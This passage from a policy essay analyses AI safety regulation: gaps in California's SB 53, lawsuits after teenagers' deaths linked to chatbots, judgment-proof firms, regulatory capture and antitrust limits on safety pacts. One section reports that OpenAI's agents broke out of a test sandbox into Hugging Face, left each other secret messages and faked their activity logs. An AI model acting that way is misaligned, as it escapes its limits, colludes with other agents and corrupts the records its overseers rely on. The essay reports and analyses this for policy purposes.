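The companies had to change little to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside evaluators, and xAI could sign without first improving on its F for safety. If the accord has an effect, it will probably be through embarrassment, because a signatory that had an accident would struggle to explain why it lacked a working board committee. Trump is also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

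### What the rules miss

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face exposed a large gap in the California law within seven months of its taking effect. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The law lists four kinds of critical incident. Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the hack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes evaluations designed to bring out such deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the test measured hacking skill, not deception, and Mission Local reports that the agents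 left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. California could arguably have demanded a report under the fourth definition, but Snow's statement suggests the state reads the law narrowly.

The law only partly covers models that developers use internally. Large developers must send California a summary of these models' risks, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential, so the public would learn little about a dangerous model that a company kept for its own research.

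Smaller companies have fewer duties. A developer that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still publish basic information and report incidents, but the section on fines covers only large developers, so the attorney general cannot use it against a smaller one. Legislators acknowledged in the law's preamble that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risks, which may require further legislation.

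Other capable models also fall below the computing threshold. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies a model's active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For DeepSeek-V3, which matches GPT-4o, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. As training becomes more efficient, ever smaller models will pose the same danger.

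Publishing an open-weight model above the threshold counts as releasing it, so a large developer that does this has to issue a report. But a company that only hosts someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the law, because it has not trained one, and nobody has to monitor the copies. The EU also exempts open-source providers from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

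California came close to stricter rules in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed and that modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law.

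### What changed after publication duties began

Large developers already published safety frameworks before California's law, as its preamble acknowledges, so comparing publication before and after the law would show little change. It is more useful to examine whether developers kept their promises more faithfully once breaking them became illegal.

The first public test came within six weeks. In February 2026, as part of its effort to regain the lead in AI coding, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped the protections against misaligned behavior that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's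 new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence.

The episode shows how a company under pressure to release a model can comply by interpreting its own rules. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

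A law that punishes companies for breaking promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic narrowed its commitment to delay dangerous models eight weeks after California's law took effect. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. In their published reasons, the companies point to competitors more than to legal risk, but the two may have reinforced each other, since a vague promise is safer for a company worried about both rivals and fines.

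Companies disclosed more accidents in 2026, but the increase can't be credited to the reporting duty, which did not require those disclosures. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the break-in. Anthropic and Meta then reported incidents of their own. As with shared software flaws, the first disclosure came from a company with no reason to hide the problem.

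OpenAI also controlled much of what outsiders could learn. The researchers it let in could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI had responded. Mandatory audits could remove such limits, but the first ones in Illinois are more than a year away.

General consumer law has already gone further than the AI law. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke the state's consumer protection law (*Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Alabama and other states had earlier demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face breach. California's attorney general is also investigating.

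### What changed after users' deaths

Lawsuits seem to have changed products more than rules requiring companies to publish information have. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company in October 2024, and in December it introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the main claims to proceed, and in November the company stopped letting anyone under 18 hold open-ended conversations.

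By then other families had sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The FTC had opened an inquiry, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. All of these put pressure on the company to give up its teenage users, though it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The pressure did not come from customers. Teenagers had been using the product heavily, and the company could have kept them.

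OpenAI acted faster. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued the company that August. Within about a week, OpenAI announced parental controls, which it launched in late September. The company denies that it caused Raine's death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The Raines' complaint also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event. This is one side's account, and no court has accepted it. If one did, hurried testing could itself become evidence of negligence, and every provider would have a reason to record how long it tested its models.

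These cases were unusually well suited to liability because the families knew which product their children had used and had the conversations to prove it. Someone who loses money to a fraudster's AI-written letters has no such record and usually can't tell which model wrote them.

California has since made both kinds of claim a little easier. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) lists a new law that prevents defendants from avoiding responsibility by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Because it applies to all companion chatbots offered in the state, a careful provider no longer risks losing those users to a rival without such procedures. Some child safety groups opposed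 the final bill because of its exemptions for industry.

### Liability when a company has no money

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. In December it reported that the winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million.

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and removes a 10% chance of a $200 million claim. A company with ample assets buys the safeguard because it avoids an expected loss of $20 million. A company worth $30 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its owners' expected loss by only $3 million, and they don't buy it. A price war makes this problem worse if it leaves more providers short of money.

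Character.AI is an imperfect example because it restricted its product while still operating. But it did so after the deaths, when the people who had made the early decisions had less at stake. In August 2024, two months before the first suit, Google hired the company's founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that bought out its early investors. The families also sued Google, and both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases. Without a co-defendant as rich as Google, the families might have had to compete with Character.AI's other creditors.

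The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. The company lost users when it excluded minors, and general chatbots from richer companies had become better at playing characters. The service is due to continue under its new owner if the court approves the sale. Buyers in this kind of sale usually take over assets free of most earlier claims.

For Zuckerberg's argument, this means that liability works best on companies like Meta. It deters start-ups with one risky product the least, and the revenue thresholds in the frontier laws also exempt them. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, because an insurer would charge a careless company more before anyone got hurt.

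### Costs, entry and capture

Rules can also protect large providers from competition. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during development and stronger security throughout. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules would raise costs for smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones, though he added that the protections may still be necessary. OpenAI had warned a year earlier that early-stage teams often can't absorb such costs.

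If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but about 0.01% for one that takes in $47 billion. The direct effect on the larger company's prices would be negligible. Prices would rise mainly if the cost kept out the new rivals that force them down.

The EU's general privacy law is a precedent for such an effect. Kesler, Kummer and two other economists found that after it took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's Play Store disappeared and new launches fell by half. That law applied to firms of every size. The American frontier laws spare small companies most of the cost, so they should affect entry much less, but they also leave small companies' models less supervised.

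Sacks has warned that large AI companies could use safety to write rules in their own favor. The Korean news site inews24, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic roughly tripled its federal lobbying spending from a year earlier, to $3.53 million, and OpenAI roughly doubled its own, to $2.22 million. According to the newspaper, the companies wanted to prevent excessive regulation and gain influence over the rules.

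The record so far fits the first of those aims better than the second. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, which lawmakers softened after industry objections. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, whose administration then chose a voluntary accord. This does not prove that the donation influenced the decision. The rules that states have passed are inexpensive to follow and mostly exempt small companies, which is not what one would expect if the large companies had captured the process to shut out rivals.

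Future rules could give some companies an advantage. OpenAI's proposal would require monitoring that OpenAI has already paid to build, and a federal system with a secret rulebook would favor companies with good contacts in Washington. Regulatory capture would be harder under a public standard whose costs grow with a developer's size or its model's danger.

### Agreements between rivals

American competition law makes it risky for providers to agree to slow down, which would be the obvious remedy if competition causes the problem. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay releases or cap training would restrict what they sell.

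Competitors who agree to limit competition may violate antitrust law even if they mean well. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous designs. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that competitors can't defend such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The engineers' argument was close to the common one that competition makes AI less safe, and the Court said such arguments should be made to Congress.

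Some past agreements between rivals also made products worse. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The three companies had the technology to do better. AI providers that coordinated on safety could likewise agree on the lowest standard that all of them would accept.

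A company can face legal action just for what it tells a rival. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, because its chief executive used a call with investors to tell a rival on what terms he would end a price war. A lab that announces it will pause if others do is talking about safety rather than prices, but its lawyers will probably still want the wording vague. That is unfortunate because, in Choi and colleagues' model, a believable announcement can stop firms from racing out of fear.

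Antitrust law usually allows rivals to share safety research and agree on how to test models, and it protects them when they lobby together for regulation. The regular meetings on standards that the accord calls for fall mostly within these limits, as does the industry-funded evaluation body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed. A shared release schedule would fall outside them, and the president's signature on the accord does not exempt the companies from the Sherman Act.

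Three state lawmakers, including Wiener, nevertheless asked the leading companies in September to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Under such a pact, the companies could take the first step of Amodei's plan, which is to have outside evaluators in every frontier company. A common limit on the pace of development would carry much less legal risk if Congress imposed it or passed an exemption, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.
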